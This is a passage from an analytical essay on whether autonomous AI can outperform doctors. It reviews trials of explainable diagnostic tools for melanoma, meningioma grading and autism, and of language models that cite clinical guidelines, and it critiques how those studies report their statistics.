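Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, make the stronger claim in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which JAMA published in August 2026 and Khosla's investment firm excerpts on its website. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who depend on it lose skill. They say that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together, and a doctor who steps in to correct it will tend to make care worse.

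The last step can be true, but it doesn't follow from AI being more accurate. A doctor improves the AI's results if she corrects more errors than she adds by overruling right answers. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases. A doctor who corrects three of its five errors and overrules one right answer raises the total to 97, even if she would have got only 75 right alone. If she overrules four right answers instead of one, the total falls to 94. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers she could wrongly overrule, so Emanuel and Khosla are right that the doctor's task gets harder.

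The trials with doctors give their claim less support than the 2023 result suggests.

| Trial and AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: GPT-4 in late 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues: custom GPT-4 in winter 2024–25 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| ALLIANCE, from MedPage Today: Prof. Valmed | 35% | 33% | 33% |

The first two rows are scores for written reasoning, and the third is the share of correct first diagnoses. Only the first row shows AI alone clearly ahead of doctors who used it. Cusacovich and colleagues also found no significant difference between AI alone and doctors using it, and Roemer and colleagues found that students did better with the LLM than the LLM did alone. Still, none of these trials shows that doctors reliably improve on the AI.

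The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, rejects the conclusion. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA's new framework keeps physicians central to patient care. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". This doesn't address Emanuel and Khosla's claim, which covers only cognitive tasks that researchers can score.

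Whyte's objections to the evidence are stronger. He told *Wired* that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that some contradicted the article's conclusions, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网 in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). He also pointed to a February 2026 *Nature* article, which found that most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot.

"AI alone" in these trials still depended on clinicians. In the trials by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues, clinicians had examined the patient, picked out the relevant findings and written them up before the model received the case. In the emergency study, hospital staff had written the records. Without a doctor, the patient has to supply much of this information and may not know which details are important, so a fair test of autonomous AI would have to start with the patient.

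Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Khosla invests in technology companies and the AMA represents the profession that AI might replace. They are also partly talking about different times. Emanuel and Khosla predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows by 2030, while Whyte told Owens that physicians have to be involved "as it is today".

The age of the models favours Emanuel and Khosla's side of the argument. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, GPT-4o from May 2024 and o1-preview from September 2024, and developers have released much stronger models since. AI alone might well score higher in a new trial, but whether doctors using it would also do better depends on how they handle its remaining errors. The doctors in the trials by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues had time for six cases at most, too few to study rare errors.

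## Suggestions explained by diagnostic criteria: melanoma, brain tumours and autism

Explaining an AI suggestion with diagnostic criteria gives the clinician separate findings to check, which should help her catch the AI's mistakes as well as accept its right answers. These findings might be white lines in the middle of a suspicious mole and black dots near its edge, or might include the number of dividing cells in a brain tumour.

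A heat map shows a dermatologist which area of an image influenced the software's suggestion, but she has to guess why. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "interpretability gap". If she finds something suspicious in the coloured area, she will probably assume that the software responded to it too, although it may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark.

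Developers have still mostly used images to explain AI suggestions. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen explained the AI's answer with images, and only eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

### Reasons used and reasons attached afterwards

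Some software checks for the criteria first and then applies a rule to them, such as "melanoma if at least two are present", while other software makes the diagnosis first and then attaches criteria to it. The list of criteria shown on the screen can look the same in both cases.

The difference matters when the clinician finds a mistake in the explanation. Suppose an AI suggests melanoma because of white lines and black dots, and the dermatologist sees that the dots are specks of dirt. If the software used these criteria to reach its suggestion, only one is left and the suggestion should change to a harmless mole. If it added the criteria afterwards, the suggestion never depended on the dots, so she still doesn't know whether the diagnosis is wrong.

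The criteria make only the last step transparent. The dermatologist can see that two criteria led to "melanoma", but not how the software recognised white lines. The rule can also fail even when every finding is correct, because some harmless moles have two melanoma features.

### Melanoma: more confidence, little more accuracy

Chanda and colleagues built their 2024 system to derive its diagnosis from the criteria. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 magnified photographs of biopsy-confirmed melanomas and moles. From a list of 18 criteria, they chose those that justified each diagnosis and outlined where they saw them. Ten criteria pointed to melanoma, and eight, such as a single pattern in a single colour, pointed to a mole. No official guideline covers how to tell the two apart in these photographs, so the researchers compiled the list from published sources and had a panel of dermatologists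 approve it.

The software learned to recognise these criteria, and it suggests melanoma if it finds at least two from the melanoma list. It was right about as often as an ordinary image-reading network (81% against 80%), so using human criteria did not measurably reduce its accuracy. It also responded more to the mole than to the surrounding skin, so its answers are less likely to be caused by rulers and pen marks.

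In the reader study, 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, judged the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone the first time, then saw the AI's diagnosis, and finally saw the diagnosis with its criteria named and outlined. The AI's diagnosis alone raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of melanomas and moles they got right) from 66.2% to 72.3%, and the criteria added little to that.

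| Measure | AI diagnosis alone | AI diagnosis with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's decision (1 to 10) | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the increases in confidence and trust were statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues report these increases as 12% and 18%, which makes them sound larger than they were. The average scores in the table, calculated from the published figures, rose by only about 0.3 points each. The researchers probably averaged the percentage change for each image, which counts a rise from 2 to 4 as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%.

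There were only two possible diagnoses, so clinicians were right after a wrong suggestion only if they disagreed with it. The agreement figures therefore imply that accuracy after wrong advice fell from 37% to about 32% when the criteria appeared. If the AI was wrong on 19% of the images, accuracy after right advice rose from about 80% to 82%. We would expect this pattern if the criteria simply made advice more persuasive, without exposing wrong suggestions. On these estimates, the criteria would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 73% of the time.

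The fall after wrong advice was not statistically significant, since each clinician saw only about three wrong suggestions. But the overall rise in agreement with the AI was significant, so the criteria led clinicians to follow it more, with no sign that they did so selectively.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique used to take these magnified photographs, tended to gain slightly more from the criteria. Those who rarely used it were the most accurate group with the plain diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when the criteria were added. This may be because a clinician has to recognise "polymorphous vessels" before she can judge whether the AI is right about them.

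Even experts often chose different criteria for the same image. The overlap between two clinicians' choices averaged 0.28 on a scale from 0 (no criteria in common) to 1 (identical choices), about the same as between a clinician's and the AI's. The clinicians may have agreed on what was visible but disagreed about which features mattered. Either way, a dermatologist has no strong reason to reject the AI's diagnosis just because its criteria differ from hers.

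One of the criteria, "melanoma simulator", was also impossible to check. It means a mole that looks like a melanoma but isn't one, so it restates the diagnosis instead of giving a reason for it. One of the annotating dermatologists had used it for most moles, and it became the AI's most common explanation for them. Many participants disagreed with it. When clinicians and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians trusted the AI more if its criteria matched their own, but this did not hold when both diagnosed a mole.

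### The eye-tracking study

Accuracy did improve in a second experiment by the same group. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged 16 images with the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with its criteria as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. This gain is equivalent to less than half an image more judged correctly per dermatologist, but it was statistically significant.

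All participants saw the criteria the second time, so practice could explain some of the gain. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely remember individual medical images, but people can get better at a task without remembering the examples. A control group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have shown whether practice contributed.

The researchers suggest that they found a gain this time because the AI was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and the display showed only the criterion for which the AI's confidence was highest. They write that the 2024 system had shown every criterion it detected, including doubtful ones. But according to the 2024 paper, that system showed only the strongly supported criteria, or the single most likely one if none had strong support, which is closer to the new display.

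The new system also reached its diagnosis differently. The earlier one could learn only from images that dermatologists had annotated, which limited its accuracy. To use unannotated images as well, Chanda and colleagues gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria. The two outputs share most of the network, so the criteria are more closely tied to the diagnosis than a chatbot's commentary on another program's answer would be. But the diagnosis is no longer derived from the criteria, so rejecting one of them would not change it.

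So only the version with the looser link between reasons and diagnosis improved accuracy. Too much else had changed to credit the looser link, but the result does show that dermatologists can do better with criteria that the software did not use to reach its answer.

The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. With the plain diagnosis, their eyes paused on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 when they disagreed. With the criteria, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7, though the extra pauses may partly reflect time spent reading the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the number of pauses did not differ significantly between the two phases, so there is no evidence that the criteria led dermatologists to examine those images more closely.

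Dermatologists looked most closely when they disagreed with the AI. This is sensible, but it means they will scrutinise a wrong suggestion less if it matches their own first impression.

### Grading a meningioma

Brain tumour grading is a stricter test of diagnostic criteria because some of them have numerical cut-offs. *xPath* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for grading meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours in adults. The World Health Organization (WHO) divides meningiomas into three grades. Grade I tumours need surgery or radiotherapy, while grades II and III often need both. Grading a tumour too low can delay treatment, and grading it too high can lead to unnecessary treatment.

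To grade a tumour by the WHO's 2007 criteria, which xPath follows, a pathologist examines thin, stained slices of it under a microscope. She scans them at low magnification, then zooms in to 400× magnification to count dividing cells (mitoses) in ten neighbouring fields of view. A tumour with 4 to 19 mitoses is grade II, and one with 20 or more is grade III.

If she counts fewer than four, the tumour is still grade II if its cells have grown into brain tissue, if it is one of two particular subtypes, or if it has at least three of five other features, which include dead tissue and unusually crowded cells. A few other findings make it grade III instead, whatever the count. If the tumour meets none of these criteria, it is grade I.

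The criteria don't specify which ten fields to count, so two pathologists can count different parts of the same slide and arrive at different grades. xPath uses the block of ten fields where it detects the most mitoses. This makes the count repeatable, but it adds a rule that isn't in the WHO criteria and always gives the highest count the software can find.

The tool shows a suggested grade above a list of eight criteria, with an arrow pointing to the one that decided the grade. If the pathologist clicks on the mitosis count, she sees small images of the cells that the AI counted, each with a probability and a heat map. Another click takes her to the cell's location on the slide. She can approve or decline each cell or overrule a whole criterion. Because the suggested grade is based on the criteria, it updates to reflect her corrections.

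### What the pathologists did with the evidence

Twelve pathology professionals, eight of them residents, tested xPath. They graded seven of 12 cases correctly (58%) with an ordinary slide viewer and 17 of 20 (85%) with xPath. The difference could be due to chance, since Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.12. The study used only six different cases, all from the hospital that had supplied the AI's training images.

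The pathologists used the criteria as intended in some cases. In one, xPath had found 19 mitoses, one short of grade III. The pathologist searched further, found five more and raised the grade. A result of seven, well inside the range for grade II, gave pathologists less reason to keep looking. Pathologists could see from the cut-offs when more checking could change the grade, which a probability alone would not have shown.

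Pathologists using xPath could also recognise false findings. One noticed that the AI had apparently counted some neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, as dividing cells. Checking took time, and pathologists averaged 7 minutes 13 seconds per case with xPath, over a minute longer than with the ordinary viewer, but they said xPath took less effort.

All three errors with xPath were grades that were too low, which Gu and colleagues attribute to overreliance. The pathologists had spent most of their effort on the evidence that xPath displayed, which may have been accurate but was incomplete, and they missed features that xPath had failed to detect. One admitted, "I got caught up in looking at the boxes".

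The eight criteria that xPath lists were not equally well supported. xPath detected mitoses with a trained network but brain invasion with a crude rule, which classified tissue as tumour or brain by how many cell nuclei it contained. The researchers had not validated this rule. Most of the pathologists thought it was faster to look for invasion themselves and did not rely on the AI's recommendations. They were probably right, but a less experienced user might assume that all eight criteria are equally reliable.

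### Autism criteria in a child's records

The published criteria for autism describe behaviour, so software can look for that behaviour in what parents and clinicians have written about a child. *Understanding end-user contexts and identifying design preferences* (2026), a study of another autism tool, recommends linking a tool's reasons to clinical information that users can observe. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a system that does this, Autism Diagnostic Identification Software (ADIS).

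ADIS looks for seven criteria from DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Three concern social communication and four concern restricted or repetitive behaviour. A language model reads each sentence in the record and underlines the ones that match a criterion. For example, it labels "He does not interact much with other children" as A1, a criterion for social interaction. ADIS then counts the criteria it has found and applies the DSM-5 rule for how many a diagnosis requires. Its suggestion is therefore based on the criteria, as in xPath.

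A clinician can check whether an underlined sentence fits the criterion, but not whether the sentence accurately describes the child. If the record doesn't mention a behaviour, she can't tell whether it was absent or nobody wrote it down.

The experiment had 21 participants, 11 of whom had completed their medical training. Each read four real records, two with ADIS and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. The researchers scored these decisions against an expert's diagnosis. This is a harsh standard, because a doctor may reasonably refer a child who turns out not to have autism.

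| Participants | Correct without ADIS | Correct when ADIS was right | Correct when ADIS was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed training | 15 of 22 (68%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Still in training | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| All | 28 of 42 (66.7%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |

Overall accuracy with ADIS was 57.1%, lower than without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants did slightly worse with correct suggestions than with no tool, so the table does not support Leroy and colleagues' conclusion that ADIS supported accuracy when its suggestion was right. The comparison is imperfect because the decisions made without ADIS included the two cases that it got wrong, but the results show no clear benefit to weigh against the harm.

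The sharp contrast between trained participants and those still in training fits the idea that experience protects against wrong advice. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on ten decisions made with wrong suggestions. Participants still in training made four of these decisions, all incorrect. If one had been correct, their accuracy would have been 25% instead of zero.

Six of those ten decisions also concerned a child whose record stated that the child had autism, a sentence the researchers had left in by accident. ADIS suggested that the child did not have autism. Two of the six participants who saw this suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the same record without ADIS. These numbers are too small to show that ADIS caused the difference. But four people who saw the suggestion rejected or overlooked an explicit statement of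 the diagnosis, which suggests that some of them did not read the record closely.

Participants were no less confident after wrong suggestions. On a scale where 1 meant "confident" and 2 meant "very confident", they averaged 1.40 when ADIS was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. Without ADIS, they averaged 1.09.

### Which errors criteria can expose

Criteria make false findings much easier to catch than missed ones. When the software marks a cell or sentence as evidence of a finding, the clinician can check it and reject the finding if it is wrong. A missed finding has no mark, so she has to search the rest of the slide or record to discover it, which is the work the software was supposed to save her.

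This explains much of what happened with xPath and ADIS. The pathologists caught false mitoses but missed the features that xPath had missed. In the case with the leaked diagnosis, ADIS suggested "no autism" because it had counted too few criteria, so its conclusion would have been wrong even if every underlined sentence had been correct.

Adding more readers has a similar limitation. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 32 pathology professionals used AI support to look for mitoses in images of meningiomas. The researchers then combined the answers of three readers at a time by majority vote. Voting cut the share of marked cells that were not mitoses from 17.6% with one reader to 9.8%, but the share of mitoses missed fell only from 18.3% to 15.7%.

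The three lines of research therefore give little support to the hope that criteria help clinicians spot wrong suggestions in general. If anything, the melanoma figures suggest that criteria make wrong suggestions slightly more convincing. The xPath and ADIS studies had no group that saw the same suggestions without criteria. A proper test would show clinicians the same wrong diagnoses with and without their criteria, and would include errors caused by false findings and by missed ones.

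Software can miss fewer findings if it marks more of the ones it is unsure about. Several pathologists in the xPath study preferred this, because they could quickly reject a false mitosis but might never find one the software had left out. But false marks also raise the mitosis count, so the suggested grade may be too high until the pathologist removes them. In ADIS, clinicians can already make the labelling stricter or more lenient with a slider, which also updates the suggested diagnosis, but some participants found the slider confusing.

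## Language models that cite clinical guidelines

A diagnostic criterion names one finding, so a clinician can check it by looking at the slide or the child's record. But a guideline can run to dozens of pages and cover many kinds of patient, and few doctors have time to search one during a consultation. An LLM can answer immediately from its training, but the answer may be based on an old edition, and the model can't reliably identify the source of a claim. Developers therefore connect the model to a library of guidelines and have it cite them.

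### From the patient's notes to a cited answer

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, the kind of retrieval that the Madrid assistant used. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* explains that developers divide the source texts into chunks and place each chunk in a "vector space". This means converting each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. Developers build this index before any doctor asks a question.

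When a doctor enters a case, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and picks out the passages closest to it. The LLM receives the case and those passages, with instructions to base its answer on the passages and cite them. For the 71-year-old woman with the cough, the software might find a passage about X-rays for older adults with suspected pneumonia, and the model might write "arrange a chest X-ray" with a link to that passage. If the guideline changes, the developers can replace the document without retraining the model.

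Dividing a guideline into chunks can separate a recommendation from its context. For example, one chunk may recommend an antibiotic dose, while the heading that limits it to young children is in the previous chunk. Google's researchers avoided this problem in AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an experimental system that talks to patients by text. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) describe its two parts in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. One part talks to the patient, and the other, the management agent, has up to a minute to plan tests and treatment.

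The management agent's library had 627 documents. Of these, 527 came from NICE, the body that issues guidance for health care in the UK, and 100 from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. This was about five times more text than the model could take in at once, so the agent works in stages:

1. It writes up to five search queries about the patient and compares them with the title and a short abstract of each document.
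2. It loads the closest matches in full, about six documents on average.
3. It drafts four plans, then merges them into one, with a citation for each item.

The agent adds citations while planning, so no separate program has to look for sources afterwards. The software limits the citations to a fixed format and set of values based on the retrieved documents, which should prevent the agent from inventing a guideline. The agent could still cite a real guideline for advice that the guideline doesn't contain.

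Doctors can already use services with a similar aim. One is OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions and is designed to cite authoritative documents such as guidelines, according to Kaul and Khurshid (2026) in *Position*. They criticize how it uses those documents.

### AMIE against 21 physicians

Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Patient actors went through every case twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician. AMIE and the physicians could both consult the guideline library. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had written them.

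| Specialists' rating at the first visit | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 88% | 74% |
| Treatment precise enough | 94% | 67% |
| Treatment in line with guidelines | 89% | 75% |
| Treatment backed by an explicit reference | 98% | 86% |

At later visits, the difference in overall appropriateness was no longer statistically significant, but AMIE's treatments remained closer to the guidelines (93% against 81% at the third visit).

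The set-up favoured AMIE. The researchers built each case around one NICE document and one from BMJ Best Practice, but physicians in Canada and India normally have other guidance to follow. AMIE could also process six guidelines within a minute, while a physician had to look them up and read them. No doctor used AMIE's advice, so the study measured how good the advice was but not what doctors would do with it.

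A separate test of 600 questions about medicines showed that access to the right source doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On the easier questions, physicians who had the relevant drug label answered 67.4% correctly, and AMIE, which could search the drug references, answered 73.8% correctly.

### Finding the right guideline and reading it correctly

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) measured where such systems make errors. The team, mostly at Google, used the company's Gemini models to turn BMJ Best Practice articles into thousands of written cases with reference answers. Another Gemini model graded the responses on a four-point scale. A plan counted as adherent only if it got the top grade, for matching the recommendation or being an acceptable alternative.

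In one test, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five articles from a list of 354 titles. Its choices included the right one in 97.3% of cases about treatment but only 56.1% of cases about possible diagnoses. The articles are organised by disease, so the right one is easy to find when the diagnosis is known but hard to find from a symptom such as breathlessness. This is a serious limitation for diagnosis, because if a search returns only pneumonia guidelines for a woman with heart failure, the model may cite them in a treatment plan for the wrong disease.

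A failed search doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The strongest models had close to 90% adherence or more on the diagnostic cases, so they could often make the right suggestion without the article. But if a model cited an unrelated article for a correct diagnosis, the doctor would still be unable to check it.

The researchers also varied what the model could read. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash on 3,200 cases.

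| What the model had besides the case | Adherent plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.8% |
| Web search results | 77.0% |
| Full articles it had chosen | 82.1% |
| Excerpts from articles it had chosen | 86.2% |
| The right article in full | 87.0% |
| The right excerpt | 93.0% |

Even when the model had the right article, 13% of its plans fell short. Bergamaschi and colleagues explain that a full article covers many patient groups, degrees of severity and stages of treatment, which can lead the model away from the recommendation that applies. This suggests a drawback to AMIE's approach, since loading whole guidelines preserves the context but also brings in recommendations for other patients. The advantage of excerpts is probably exaggerated, though, because the researchers had generated the cases from the same excerpts, so the right excerpt came close to supplying the answer.

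### Old editions and other countries

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested language models on 630 cases they wrote about guideline recommendations that had recently changed. Giving the models the current edition raised adherence by 15 points on average, but every model did worse with the old edition than with no document.

One case was a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Earlier US guidance recommended medication at this blood pressure only if the risk was at least 10%, so he would have received advice on diet and exercise. A 2025 guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he should now get medication as well. If the software cites the earlier guidance, a doctor who follows the link will find that the source supports the advice. She can catch the mistake only if she notices the date or knows about the change.

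Current guidelines also conflict. For a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 4.5%, the US edition of BMJ Best Practice recommends starting a statin, while the international edition, which follows NICE here, advises against starting one routinely. In 731 pairs of cases like this, models given no document scored 11.1 points higher on the US version. On the international version, web search raised adherence by 4.2 points, while giving the models the matching article raised it by 18.9.

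Sometimes the models used British terms, such as calling 999 for an ambulance, while applying US criteria. A British doctor could easily assume from the wording that the advice followed British guidance. Software can avoid some of these errors if it has the doctor's location, but it should also show when two guidelines conflict. Kaul and Khurshid criticise OpenEvidence for failing to do this for a real patient at the Mayo Clinic. Its answer relied on guidelines from 2018, did not take into account the patient's more precise laboratory results, and did not mention that newer sources might interpret them differently.

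### A guideline for another kind of patient

Kaul and Khurshid also gave OpenEvidence a case based on a published report. An 87-year-old woman with heart disease had swollen ankles and was unsteady on her feet. She did not reliably take her five medicines, and a new scan showed that her heart was pumping less well.

Her doctor realised that her diltiazem was causing the swelling. The furosemide she was taking for the swelling was making her low potassium worse. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which they mistake a drug's side effect for a new problem and prescribe another drug for it. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and switched a third medicine to a once-daily version. According to the report, this successfully treated both the swelling and the heart condition.

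OpenEvidence recommended more furosemide and two additional kinds of medicine, a plan it labelled "guideline-directed". The plan was appropriate for her heart failure but unsuitable for her, because she already struggled to take five medicines. Kaul and Khurshid also tried two medical versions of ChatGPT, which identified that she wasn't taking her medicines reliably but missed the cascade as well.

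A heart failure guideline covers how to treat heart failure, but recognising a prescribing cascade requires reviewing why each drug was prescribed. The plan therefore has the same weakness as the 12-medicine regimen that Boyd and colleagues assembled from several guidelines in 2005. However, this single case, chosen by critics, shows only that OpenEvidence can make the mistake, not how often it does, and nobody knows how the woman would have done on the other plan.

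### Citations that do not support the sentence

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. The 87-year-old's plan failed on the third. Whether a source supports a claim is easier to measure at scale, because a reader can check it by comparing a sentence with a document.

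Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built SourceCheckup, a tool that checks whether an LLM's sources support its medical answers. One LLM writes a question from a medical text, and the model under test answers in two or three sentences with links to its sources. An LLM then splits the answer into separate medical facts and looks for each one in the cited pages. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), includes the prompts.

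The researchers tested seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some of the sources contradicted them. GPT-4o with web search was one of the better models, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors' assessments agreed with these results.

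Retrieval solved the more basic problem of broken links. Stanford HAI reports that in the earlier tests, four of five models produced many links that didn't work. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first, did not. Up to 30% of its statements were still unsupported, so a working link is weak evidence that the page supports the statement.

A statement can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. A model may give a correct dose that it learned in training and cite a page that doesn't mention it. The patient may come to no harm, but the doctor can no longer use the citation to tell a correct dose from an invented one. Spot checks can easily miss the problem. If three of the ten citations in a plan are bad and the doctor opens two at random, there is a 47% chance that both will be good.

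Most of the models in the earlier tests had to supply links from memory, and the published study dates from April 2025, so the rates may overstate the problem for newer models with a fixed library of guidelines. Better methods can also reduce the problem. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses several rounds of retrieval and citation, which improved both precision (the share of citations that support their statements) and recall (the share of statements that have a supporting citation) compared with strong existing methods.

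Specialists found an explicit guideline reference behind 98% to 100% of AMIE's treatment plans, but this doesn't establish that the cited passages support every sentence.

### Nine physicians review the AI's advice

Bergamaschi and colleagues also tested how AI advice changes doctors' plans. Nine primary care physicians divided 200 of the written cases among themselves. For each case, the physician wrote a plan using any standard reference except AI, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise the plan. The advice came from Gemini 3 Flash, which had searched the web but had not received the BMJ articles used for grading.

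Adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The starting figure was low partly because more than half of the selected cases needed hospital or specialist care.

| Type of case | Cases | Adherent before AI | Adherent after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic | 95 | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency or general hospital | 52 | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist | 53 | 30% | 60% |

Most of the physicians' changes added possible diagnoses, tests, medicines, counselling or referrals. For example, one physician saw a man who had been coughing for four weeks, with blood in his phlegm, night sweats and weight loss. The physician listed tuberculosis fourth, after lung cancer, lymphoma and HIV, and ordered a CT scan but no phlegm test. After reading the AI's advice, the physician moved tuberculosis to the top, ordered a chest X-ray and a phlegm test, and added precautions against infecting others.

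Revisions raised the grade in 51 cases and lowered it in six. Physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of cases and dropped a necessary test in 3.5%.

In another case, the physician caught an error by the AI. A 45-year-old librarian had been tired and forgetful for four months, felt the cold more than usual and had an enlarged thyroid. These signs suggested an underactive thyroid, but there were no blood results yet. The AI recommended starting a full dose of levothyroxine, a replacement hormone that patients often take for life, that day. The physician refused: "I would only start levothyroxine if the levels are low." But the physician accepted the AI's suggestions to measure free T4, a thyroid hormone, and to assess the woman's memory and mood. The physician's first plan and the AI's advice had each received the second-highest grade, and the revised plan received the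 highest.

The physician may have found the error easier to spot because the AI's advice clearly conflicted with the first plan, which said to wait for the blood results. The researchers chose this case as an illustration and didn't deliberately add wrong advice, so the study can't show how often physicians would catch such errors.

The AI's own plans got the top grade in 163 of the 200 cases (81.5%), so physicians who had read its advice still scored lower than the advice itself. They may have rejected useful suggestions, or sensibly left out tests that the patient didn't need yet. The grading can't distinguish these well. As the researchers point out, it penalises omissions more than extra tests, and an LLM can list every test in the textbook, whereas a real clinic has to pay for the tests and the patient has to undergo them.

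The size of the gain is also uncertain. No group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Physicians in the ALLIANCE trial also improved without AI.

The grader was another Gemini model. It agreed with physicians on 89% of the AI's 200 plans, but the researchers had adjusted it using those same plans, and the physicians had seen its initial grades before giving their own. The 50.5% and 70.0% figures come from its grades of plans that physicians wrote, and the researchers did not check those grades.

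### Does following the guideline mean better care?

Kaul and Khurshid object to this way of measuring quality. They argue that guidelines set general professional standards and don't describe the best treatment for an individual. People have to be able to write and follow guidelines, so their decision trees are simple and leave out unusual circumstances. They also take years to write. Following a guideline can help protect a doctor in court, so Kaul and Khurshid worry that software that relies on guidelines will give advice that is defensible but not accurate.

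On this view, adherence to guidelines is a poor measure of patient outcomes. A grader using a heart failure guideline might well have preferred OpenEvidence's plan for the 87-year-old to the plan that worked.

Kaul and Khurshid suspect that even experts fall back on guidelines when asked to grade an AI. They examined HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians, and traced about 86% of the clinical criteria to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that gap is surely due to forgetting or outdated training, as Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge. But they also cite a 2022 study which found that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which they take as a sign of more personal care.

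Some researchers want developers to train medical AI on records of what happened to real patients, and to test whether it can predict the results of randomised trials. This is currently rare. They found that 702 of 789 published evaluations of LLMs on treatment questions judged answers against guidelines or human opinion.

The case for guidelines is strongest when the alternative is a doctor's unaided memory. Guidelines draw on research into many patients, while an individual doctor treats a limited number and, as Kaul and Khurshid themselves point out, never learns how those patients would have done on another treatment. The physicians in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study mostly lost marks for leaving things out, and it is hard to see how a phlegm test for tuberculosis could be wrong for a man who was coughing up blood.

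Anyone can also read a NICE guideline, find the recommendation and dispute it. A model trained on hospital records might give better advice, but it couldn't cite a passage for the doctor to read. But not all guidance is as open as NICE's. BMJ Best Practice is licensed, so Bergamaschi and colleagues can't release their cases for others to check.

Patient records are not a simple replacement either, because doctors give stronger treatments to sicker patients, which can make a good drug appear to be linked to bad results. Kaul and Khurshid accept that most databases of these records aren't ready for large-scale training and propose a gradual change.

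The objection is also stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. Researchers can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy or the later course of the illness, so they don't need a guideline to judge who was right. For treatment, adherence is a reasonable way to check whether a doctor forgot something, but a poor way to judge a deliberate departure. Palepu and colleagues asked AMIE and the physicians whether they had intentionally deviated from a guideline and how, which would at least help a grader distinguish deliberate departures from oversights. Researchers have to follow patients after the consultation to learn whether they benefit, as was done in Kenya with AI Consult.

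### What the citation itself does to the doctor

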